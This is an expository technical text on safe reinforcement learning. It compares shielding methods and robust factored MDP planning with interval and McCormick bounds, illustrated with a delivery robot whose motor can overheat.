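| AlwaysSafe, Simão and colleagues | exact safety model | expected cost within the limit in every episode, at a chosen confidence | 24 states |
| Guided exploration, Yang and colleagues | a practice site with the same safety behaviour | expected cost within the limit for the guide alone | simulated robots with lidar |
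| Probabilistic shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | exact safety model | bounded probability of ever reaching an unsafe state | safety model with over 100,000 states |
| Robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | samples of every action in every state of the safety model | the same bound, at a chosen confidence | versions of Pacman |
| Adaptive shielding, Brorholt and colleagues | a list of the possible transitions | none for whole episodes | 2,000 states |

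### Practising with a guide

Yang and colleagues first train a policy, the *guide*, in a laboratory or simulator where accidents do no harm. The guide observes costs but no rewards, because the eventual task may be unknown. It receives a bonus for moving further at each step, which encourages it to explore. A second policy, the *student*, then learns the real task. The student earns extra reward for acting like the guide, and this incentive is stronger when the student is less safe.

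In the version that worked best, the student acts until it incurs its first cost, and then the guide controls the rest of the episode. The method uses neural networks throughout, so it never has to list the states.

The theorem covers only the guide, not the student or switching between the two. If the guide meets the limit in the laboratory, it also meets it in the real task, provided that the laboratory's limit is no higher and that, under every policy, each action has the same expected cost in both settings. When the guide takes over from the student, the cost the student has already incurred counts towards the total, which can therefore exceed the limit even if the guide's own cost stays within it.

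The tests used simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with ten runs on each of three layouts. Only two methods stayed within the limit throughout training. One was the switching version of guided exploration, and the other needed an expert policy already trained on the target task. Starting from a pre-trained policy was not enough to keep the robot safe once it began to pursue the new reward. These results exclude the costs of training the guide.

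A laboratory, like a written model, can leave out a variable. If the designer tests the delivery robot without parcels, the guide never learns that a heavy load makes the motor overheat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guide may not help if the costs or the typical course of an episode change in the real world.

### Shields that track a risk budget

Probabilistic shielding limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, rather than the expected total cost. The planner first computes, for every state of the safety model, an upper bound on the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from there. The agent then carries a *risk budget*, which starts at the limit. At each step it chooses an action and assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of the new budgets may not exceed the old budget, and no state may receive less than the bound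 computed for it.

Suppose the delivery robot's motor is warm, its fan is on, and a hot motor counts as unsafe. Driving makes the motor hot with probability 0.1, and we assume resting never does. If the robot has a budget of 0.15 for the probability of overheating, it may drive. This uses 0.1 of the budget and leaves 0.05. Because the motor avoids overheating with probability 0.9, the average budget in those outcomes is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. The robot can assign a larger share to outcomes in which the fan keeps running. With a budget of only 0.05, it may drive with probability at most 0.5.

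Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that respects the budgets meets the limit during and after training. If the minimum risks are exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all safe policies. Their shield therefore avoids the usual drawback of blocking actions state by state, which can forbid an action even when the agent could take it and stay within the limit.

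The method also scales better than AlwaysSafe, because only the safety model has to fit in a table, while a neural network learns the task. In the largest test, Pacman had to collect coins while avoiding a ghost. The safety model left out the coins, each of which would have doubled the number of states. The shielded agent stayed safe throughout training in every task. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an agent without a shield, and much more slowly where the shortest route ran past lava. Two standard algorithms for constrained learning seemed to learn the limits but did not reach the best rewards.

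Leaving out variables can reduce the reward. The optimality theorem in the 2026 paper requires that the history of the safety model also determines everything else that has happened. Pacman meets this condition because the remaining coins follow from where Pacman has been, but the six-state example does not. If the costly action in that example leads to an unsafe state and the limit is 0.1, the shield has a budget of 0.1 at the choice stage wherever the reward is. The agent can then take the costly action with probability at most 0.1 when the reward requires it, for a total reward of 0.19. It can't use the allowance left over from the occasions when the reward doesn't require that action, whereas AlwaysSafe can because it learns how often those occasions arise.

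### When the safety model also has to be learned

In 2025, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues described a known safety model as a strong assumption, and their robust version drops it. This version builds the shield for the worst model in a confidence set, so the guarantee holds whenever that set contains the true safety model. Samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer must also know either which transitions can occur or the smallest probability any of them can have.

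The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With too few samples, the confidence set was sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more, the rewards approached those of a shield built from the exact model. Shields built from the estimated probabilities alone, without margins, often broke the limit at small and medium sample sizes. Each safety rate was measured over three runs of 15 test episodes, which is too few to confirm a small accident probability. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the robust shield meets the limit.

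Collecting 20,000 samples of each of the 36 combinations of state and action in the delivery robot's safety model would take more than eight days at one step per second. The motor would be hot at the start of 240,000 of those steps. A designer would therefore collect the samples in a simulator, and the guarantee would apply to the real robot only if the simulator's probabilities were correct.

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent gather the samples during its actual task. At regular intervals they re-estimate the probabilities and compute a new shield with PRISM. The main difficulty is that a cautious shield blocks untried actions as well as risky ones, without distinguishing between them. In one task, an agent using simple smoothed estimates hardly ever left the area around its starting point. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose a completely random action on 5% of steps,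 even one that the shield would block. An episode of 100 steps then includes five unprotected actions on average.

They compared 21 configurations on five small tasks, with 100 runs each. In most tasks, the adaptive shield led to about as many accidents during training as a shield with the exact probabilities. When the agent had to collect rewards near a gravity well, 99% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe without a shield and about 4% with the adaptive one. But the agent earned a reward of only 8 with the adaptive shield, compared with 30 without a shield and 20 with the exact probabilities. In an aircraft task, 8% of episodes were unsafe, although the shield's threshold was 5%. The agent had found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it on that route because the alternatives were less certain.

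This shield also has no risk budget. It accounts only for risks in the next $h$ steps, not for those already taken. In one task, the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but with a risk of an accident along the way. With $h$ at 75 or less, the agent took the dangerous road and had an accident in 40% of episodes, the same as without a shield. With $h = 100$, it took the safe road.

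Some recent methods do not need a table of the safety model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate whether the agent can complete a whole manoeuvre safely, using safety signals for single steps. Training was considerably safer in simulated navigation tasks, with no loss of performance. *ProSh* (2025) combines a risk budget with a learned estimate of how dangerous a backup policy is. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. Its theory focuses on deterministic environments, so it would not cover a motor that overheats at random.

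*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) presents a method that learns unknown dynamics, assuming they are smooth. The designer must supply a backup controller and an *invariant set*, a set of states in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. For the delivery robot, the backup controller could make the robot rest, but finding the invariant set would still require knowing when resting is enough to stop a warm motor from becoming hot.

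## Worst-case guarantees when the probabilities are only estimated

In a *robust factored MDP*, the designer knows only that each row of each table lies in a set of possible distributions. These sets usually come from counts, like the confidence sets described earlier. The designer judges a policy by its result under the worst choice of distributions from these sets, and the robust policy is the one with the best worst-case result.

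Suppose the delivery robot's motor is warm, its fan is on, and the robot drives for two steps. With exact tables, the chance of a hot motor after the second step is 0.142. Now give every probability in those tables, except the zeros and ones, a margin of 0.02. The worst case follows by working backwards:

- On the second step, the chance of ending up hot is at most 0.12 for a warm motor with the fan on, 0.42 for a warm motor with the fan off, 0.62 for a hot motor with the fan on, and 1 for a hot motor with the fan off.
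- On the first step, the fan stops with probability at most 0.12. The later risk is then 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.12 × 0.42 = 0.156 if the motor stays warm, and 0.88 × 0.62 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.6656 if it becomes hot.
- The worst row for the motor on the first step is 0.28 cool, 0.60 warm and 0.12 hot. The overall risk is 0.60 × 0.156 + 0.12 × 0.6656 = 0.173.

For rewards, the general form is a Bellman backup with a minimum inside it:

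$$V_t(s) = \max_a \min_{P} \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big],$$

where $P$ ranges over all products of one distribution from each variable's set. For costs, the minimum and maximum change places.

The formula allows a different worst choice for every state, action and time step, which is pessimistic in a factored model. For example, the row for driving east with a warm motor and a running fan applies to 4,000 full states, but the formula may use 0.12 in some of them and 0.08 in others. The bound is still valid because the extra choices only add models to the set. It also holds if the probabilities drift over time, provided they stay within their sets.

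Tying the choices together across states would be less pessimistic but much harder. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) reports that evaluating or improving a policy is NP-hard when the worst case can come from any convex set of models. If each state and action has its own set, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that some optimal policy is deterministic and uses the same rule at every step, even if the sets aren't convex, as is usually the case in a factored model.

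### Formulas in place of numbers

*Representing and Solving Factored Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Probabilities* (Delgado, de Barros and colleagues, 2009) describes each row by linear constraints. In the paper's version of the computer network, experts disagree about how often a machine fails when its neighbour is down, so the model allows any probability from 0.6 to 0.8.

*Efficient Solutions to Factored MDPs with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (Delgado, Sanner and de Barros, 2011) extends the planner SPUDD to these models. The leaves of its decision diagrams hold formulas in the unknown probabilities, and a nonlinear solver finds the worst-case values of those probabilities for each leaf. States with the same formula share one call to the solver. Constraints on the probabilities can also link them to each other. In a traffic-light problem, the chance that a car turns can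 be anything from 0 to 1, but the chances for two lanes can differ by at most 0.1, which separate intervals could not express.

On the traffic problem and a factory problem, this method was up to a hundred times faster than listing every state. It was no faster on rings of computers, where the exact value function has little structure. The running time depended mainly on the number of solver calls, and each call could take 100 milliseconds.

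Delgado and colleagues avoid some of these calls by replacing a term with the midpoint of its range if the error is within a chosen allowance. For example, if $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.6 and $q$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, the term $4pq$ ranges from 0.08 to 0.72, so the planner would use 0.40. If the term is a cost, this understates the true worst case, which is 0.72. With rewards, the computed value can be higher than the true worst case, so it is not a valid lower bound.

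They prove a limit on the error, which a designer could subtract. But they compared running times with a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed error per round of 10% of the largest possible value. With those settings, the errors can total as much as 90% of that value, and subtracting them would leave almost no guarantee. The 2009 method, which fits a weighted sum of basis functions, has no error limit.

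### Why the product of two intervals is awkward

Schnitzer and colleagues replace the nonlinear solver with linear programs, and their bound is always valid. Their small example has two unknown probabilities with the same ranges as above. For the robot, $p$ is the chance that the motor becomes hot and $q$ is the chance that the fan stops.

| Outcome | Probability | Lowest and highest value | Distribution H | True values for p = 0.6, q = 0.3 |
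|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, fan off | $pq$ | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| hot, fan on | $p(1-q)$ | 0.14 to 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| not hot, fan off | $(1-p)q$ | 0.04 to 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| not hot, fan on | $(1-p)(1-q)$ | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Each variable's own set is *convex*, meaning that the average of any two distributions in the set is also in it, but the set of products is not convex. For example, averaging the model with $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.1$ and the model with $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$ gives a probability of (0.02 + 0.18)/2 = 0.10 to a hot motor with a stopped fan. In that average, the motor becomes hot with probability 0.4 and the fan stops with probability 0.2, so a product distribution would give 0.08 instead. The average is therefore outside the set. Standard methods for finding a worst case efficiently need a convex set.

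For a fixed $q$, the expected cost is a straight-line function of $p$, so the worst $p$ is at one end of its range. The same holds for $q$ with $p$ fixed. The worst case is therefore always at one of the four corners, so only those need checking. Which corner is worst depends on the costs. If the cost is 1 when exactly one of the two events happens, the corners give 0.26, 0.38, 0.58 and 0.54, and the worst case combines the highest $p$ with the lowest $q$. Schnitzer and colleagues prove more generally that if each set is a polytope (a region with flat sides and finitely many corners), the worst case is a product of corners, one from each set.

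Checking every product gives the exact answer, but the number of products can be huge. Suppose a variable has 20 possible next values, each with an estimated probability of 0.05 and a margin of 0.05. Its set has at least 184,756 corners, one for each way of choosing ten values to raise to 0.1 while the other ten fall to zero. Two such variables have at least 34 billion products. This example is extreme, since a row that gives most of its probability to one or two values has far fewer corners.

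### Interval arithmetic and McCormick envelopes

*Interval arithmetic* is a quick alternative that keeps only the lowest and highest probability for each joint outcome, as in the third column of the table, and requires the four probabilities to sum to 1. The modelling language of the verification program PRISM combines intervals in this way.

The method is safe because its set contains every true product, but the set also contains impossible distributions such as H. Under H, the fan stops with probability 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, although $q$ is never more than 0.3. This happens because H uses $p = 0.6$ for the first outcome and $p = 0.2$ for the third. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) describes similar spurious behaviour in models without factors and reduces it by adding bounds on groups of outcomes. Here, bounding the combined probability of the two outcomes with a stopped fan at 0.3 would exclude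 H.

Schnitzer and colleagues instead keep $p$ and $q$ in the linear program and add an unknown $h$ that stands for $pq$. A linear program can't contain the equation $h = pq$, but it can contain straight-line limits on $h$. Since $p$ is at least 0.2 and $q$ at least 0.1, the product $(p-0.2)(q-0.1)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives the first of four inequalities, and the other three come from the other combinations of bounds:

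$$h \ge 0.1p + 0.2q - 0.02, \qquad h \ge 0.3p + 0.6q - 0.18,$$

$$h \le 0.1p + 0.6q - 0.06, \qquad h \le 0.3p + 0.2q - 0.06.$$

These are the *McCormick envelopes*, which Garth McCormick published in 1976. At $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.2$, where the true value of $h$ is 0.08, they limit $h$ to between 0.06 and 0.10, whereas interval arithmetic limits it only to between 0.02 and 0.18. With envelopes for all four outcomes, the highest possible chance that the fan stops is 0.3, which is the correct value.

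For two variables with $N$ and $M$ values, the program has $4NM + 2N + 2M + 1$ constraints. The two 20-valued variables, which have 34 billion products of corners, need 1,681. With more variables, the program multiplies them in one at a time, and the number of constraints grows with the number of joint outcomes. When the delivery robot drives, its load and target stay the same, and its battery and position have two likely outcomes each. Including the motor and fan, there are 24 joint outcomes and 307 constraints. The ring of 40 computers would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ constraints for a single state and action, so a safety model with few variables is as useful here as it is in ordinary planning.

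### Tighter bounds from the same data

Schnitzer and colleagues compared the three methods on seven problems, giving every uncertain probability a margin of 0.025. In the aircraft problem, two planes fly towards each other, and the value is the guaranteed probability that the controlled plane gets past without a collision. In the chain problem, the value is the expected number of steps until two processes finish, so lower is better.

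| Problem | All corners | Interval arithmetic | McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.73 in 2,536 s | 0.65 in 6 s | 0.73 in 44 s |
| Two drones | 0.69 in 2,126 s | 0.63 in 90 s | 0.69 in 191 s |
| Stock trading | 25.43 in 68 s | 17.60 in 16 s | 25.43 in 68 s |
| Ten computers | 50.70 in 67 s | 46.66 in 34 s | 50.70 in 64 s |
| Chain | 331 in 778 s | 451 in 0.6 s | 331 in 8 s |

McCormick envelopes matched the exact value in all 42 combinations of problem and margin tested. No theorem guarantees an exact match in general, but the bound is valid even when it isn't exact. The envelopes saved no time on the computer network problem. Each machine has only two possible next values, so its set has only two corners, and checking both takes little time.

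The size of the margin affected the guarantee more than the choice of method did, so a better solver can't make up for too little data. The exact guarantee for the aircraft fell from 0.85 with a margin of 0.01 to 0.04 with a margin of 0.1. At the larger margin, interval arithmetic gave a guarantee of only 0.004.

Schnitzer and colleagues calculate the margins from data using *Clopper–Pearson intervals*, which are based on the exact binomial distribution. In the earlier example, a warm motor turned hot in 10 of 100 observations, and the bound on the whole row allowed a true probability between 0 and 0.31. Clopper–Pearson intervals for all 108 probabilities in the motor's table, again with 95% confidence overall, narrow that range to between 0.025 and 0.244.

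The total chance of error has to cover every interval in the model. A factored model has far fewer intervals than a flat one, so each can be narrower, and each also collects more observations. In a smaller version of the aircraft problem, a flat learner guaranteed a success probability of 0.50 after 1,000,000 simulated flights, with 99.99% confidence. Factored learners reached the same guarantee with far less data:

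- 300,000 flights with the older kind of bound, which adds up the errors of the separate tables
- 100,000 flights with Clopper–Pearson intervals and interval arithmetic
- 60,000 flights with Clopper–Pearson intervals and McCormick envelopes

In a computer-network problem, McCormick envelopes needed 13,000 runs to match the guarantee that the flat method gave with a million. In a problem with two drones they needed 1,300, but the matched guarantee was a success probability of only 0.07.

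### From measurements to a factored model

Temperatures and positions are continuous, so a table can't list all their values. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) uses structured interval models for systems whose equations are known. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Mahdi Nazeri, Frederik Mathiesen and colleagues, November 2026) builds such models from measurements alone.

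The method first divides the range of each variable into cells, with an extra cell for everything outside the range. Each state of the new model combines one cell per variable. Each measurement records a starting state, an action and the next state. For every starting cell and action, the method has to bound the probability of reaching each cell at the next step.

Each measurement starts from one point, but the bound has to hold for every point in the starting cell, so the designer must supply a *Lipschitz constant* for each variable. This constant limits how much the variable's next value can change per unit change in the starting state when the random disturbance stays the same. Suppose the robot's motor starts at 61 °C, in the middle of the cell from 60 to 62 °C, and reaches 63.2 °C one step later. If the constant is 0.5 and we ignore the other variables, the same disturbance would have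 taken every other point in the cell to between 62.7 and 63.7 °C. If the next reading had been 63.8 °C, the range would be 63.3 to 64.3 °C, which overlaps two cells.

The method makes such a range for every variable and counts along each axis separately. Ranges that lie entirely inside a cell count towards the lower bound for that cell, and ranges that overlap it count towards the upper bound. Suppose that out of 5,000 measurements, 3,000 ranges (a share of 0.60) lie inside the cell from 62 to 64 °C and 4,250 (0.85) overlap it. Clopper–Pearson bounds, at the confidence level required in one of the larger experiments, widen the interval from 0.60–0.85 to 0.56–0.88.

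Most of the width in this example comes from the size of the starting cell, so more measurements would barely reduce it. Smaller cells would reduce it more, but there would be more of them to sample. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which also assumes a known limit of this kind, notes that the widened ranges can add transitions that never occur in the data.

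A *simulation relation* links the model back to the real system. It requires that, for every point in a cell and every action, the model's set contain a distribution that matches the real probabilities of reaching each cell. If it does, the robot can run any policy from the model by looking up its current cell and taking the policy's action there. Its real chance of success is then at least the worst-case chance in the model. Nazeri and colleagues prove that this bound holds for all policies at once with the chosen confidence. The planner can therefore search for the best policy using the same data that produced the model, without weakening the guarantee.

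### What the factored version saves

With $n$ variables, $\kappa$ cells for each and $|A|$ actions, a flat interval model stores a lower and an upper bound for every pair of states, while the factored model stores them for each variable separately:

$$\text{flat: } 2\kappa^{2n}|A|, \qquad \text{factored: } 2n\kappa^{n+1}|A|.$$

For a robot moving in a plane, with two position and two speed variables each divided into 30 cells, and nine actions, the full model has 1.2 × 10¹³ numbers and the factored model has 1.7 × 10⁹, a ratio of 6,750. The measured saving was smaller, from 80 gigabytes to 3.4, because both programs leave out zero entries.

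Nazeri and colleagues tested both versions on five simulated systems. The table gives the guaranteed probability of reaching a goal, with 95% confidence and 5,000 samples for each state and action.

| System | Variables | Flat guarantee | Factored guarantee | Flat memory | Factored memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 98.2% | 98.5% | 32 MB | 11 MB |
| Pendulum | 2 | 77.7% | 81.3% | 162 MB | 35 MB |
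| Mountain car | 2 | 59.4% | 62.6% | 369 MB | 140 MB |
| Unicycle | 3 | 56.3% | 76.0% | 6.2 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Planar robot | 4 | out of memory | 78.8% | 80 GB | 3.4 GB |

The unicycle is a vehicle that has to steer around a wall. The factored model raised its guarantee from 0.1% to 27% with 1,000 samples for each state and action, and from 86% to 92% with 25,000, so it helps most when data are scarce.

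Having fewer intervals explains only part of the gain. By Nazeri and colleagues' sample-size formula, it reduces the data the unicycle needs for a given margin by about 23%. The other advantage comes from counting along one axis at a time. In the flat method, a measurement counts towards a lower bound only if its range fits inside the target cell along every axis at once, which becomes less likely with each added variable.

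The unicycle has 125,000 cells and nine actions, so taking 5,000 samples for each combination of cell and action still requires 5.6 billion measurements. Collecting them at one per second would take 178 years.

Much of this is avoidable in principle, because the method treats every variable as a parent of every other. The unicycle's next heading depends only on its present heading and the steering, and each coordinate of its next position depends only on that coordinate's present value, the heading and the speed. Starting from 2,500 well-chosen cells, a fiftieth of the present number, would cover every row that matters. Nazeri and colleagues leave this to future work.

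Using fewer parents would not reduce the number of states. A planner would still have to compute a value for every combination of cells, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. The planar robot already has 810,000, and two more variables with 30 cells each would raise that to 729 million. The published running times cover only building the model, not planning with it.

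### What a certificate covers

A certificate from either method is a lower bound on a particular policy's expected value, or probability of success, in the real system. As with the earlier guarantees for systems that learn, the stated confidence applies to the datasets that could have been collected, so at 95% confidence up to one dataset in twenty may lead to a wrong certificate.

The certificate applies to the finished policy, not to the runs that supplied the data. Schnitzer and colleagues collected their data with an optimistic policy, which doesn't limit the cost incurred while exploring. Both methods also optimise a single objective, so they can find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost but not the most rewarding policy within a cost limit. A designer could still choose a policy for its reward and compute its worst-case cost afterwards, much as AlwaysSafe tests its ground policy.

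If the sets come from a model that omits a parent, such as the robot's load, they can be narrow and still exclude the true probability under a new policy. The Lipschitz constants have a similar weakness, because measurements can reveal that a constant is too low but can't confirm that it is high enough. For example, a motor that warms gradually until a bearing seizes may satisfy the assumed limit in every measurement before the failure.

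Both methods also assume that, given the present state and action, the variables change independently. Nazeri and colleagues prove that if the real probabilities of reaching the cells don't factor, no set of products can contain them, however wide the intervals. Suppose two faults occur together with probability 0.1 and never occur alone. If $p$ and $q$ are the separate probabilities of the two faults, a product would need $pq = 0.1$, $p(1-q) = 0$ and $(1-p)q = 0$. The last two conditions both hold only if $p$ and $q$ are both 0 or both 1, so $pq$ cannot be 0.1.

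A shared cause affects the worst-case value less, because a bound that holds at every corner of the set of models also holds for every average of models in the set. The bound therefore remains valid if the intervals include the fault probabilities both with and without the shared cause. Intervals estimated from pooled data usually don't. If one blown fuse causes both faults, the data will give each fault an interval around 0.1, but its true probability is 1 when the fuse has blown and 0 when it hasn't.

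It is harder to guarantee that something will *never* happen than to guarantee reaching a goal. If the motor never reached an unsafe temperature in 5,000 measurements from some cell, the upper bound on the probability that it does so in one step is still about 0.0045 at the strictness used above. If every cell has such a bound, the worst-case chance of overheating is about 20% over 50 steps and 90% over 500. It reaches 100% over unlimited time, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is zero, however much data the designer collects and however safe the real motor is. Nazeri and colleagues suggest adding knowledge of how large the random disturbances can be. If the designer knows that no disturbance can heat the motor by more than 5 °C in one step, they can set the probability of larger jumps to exactly zero in the model.
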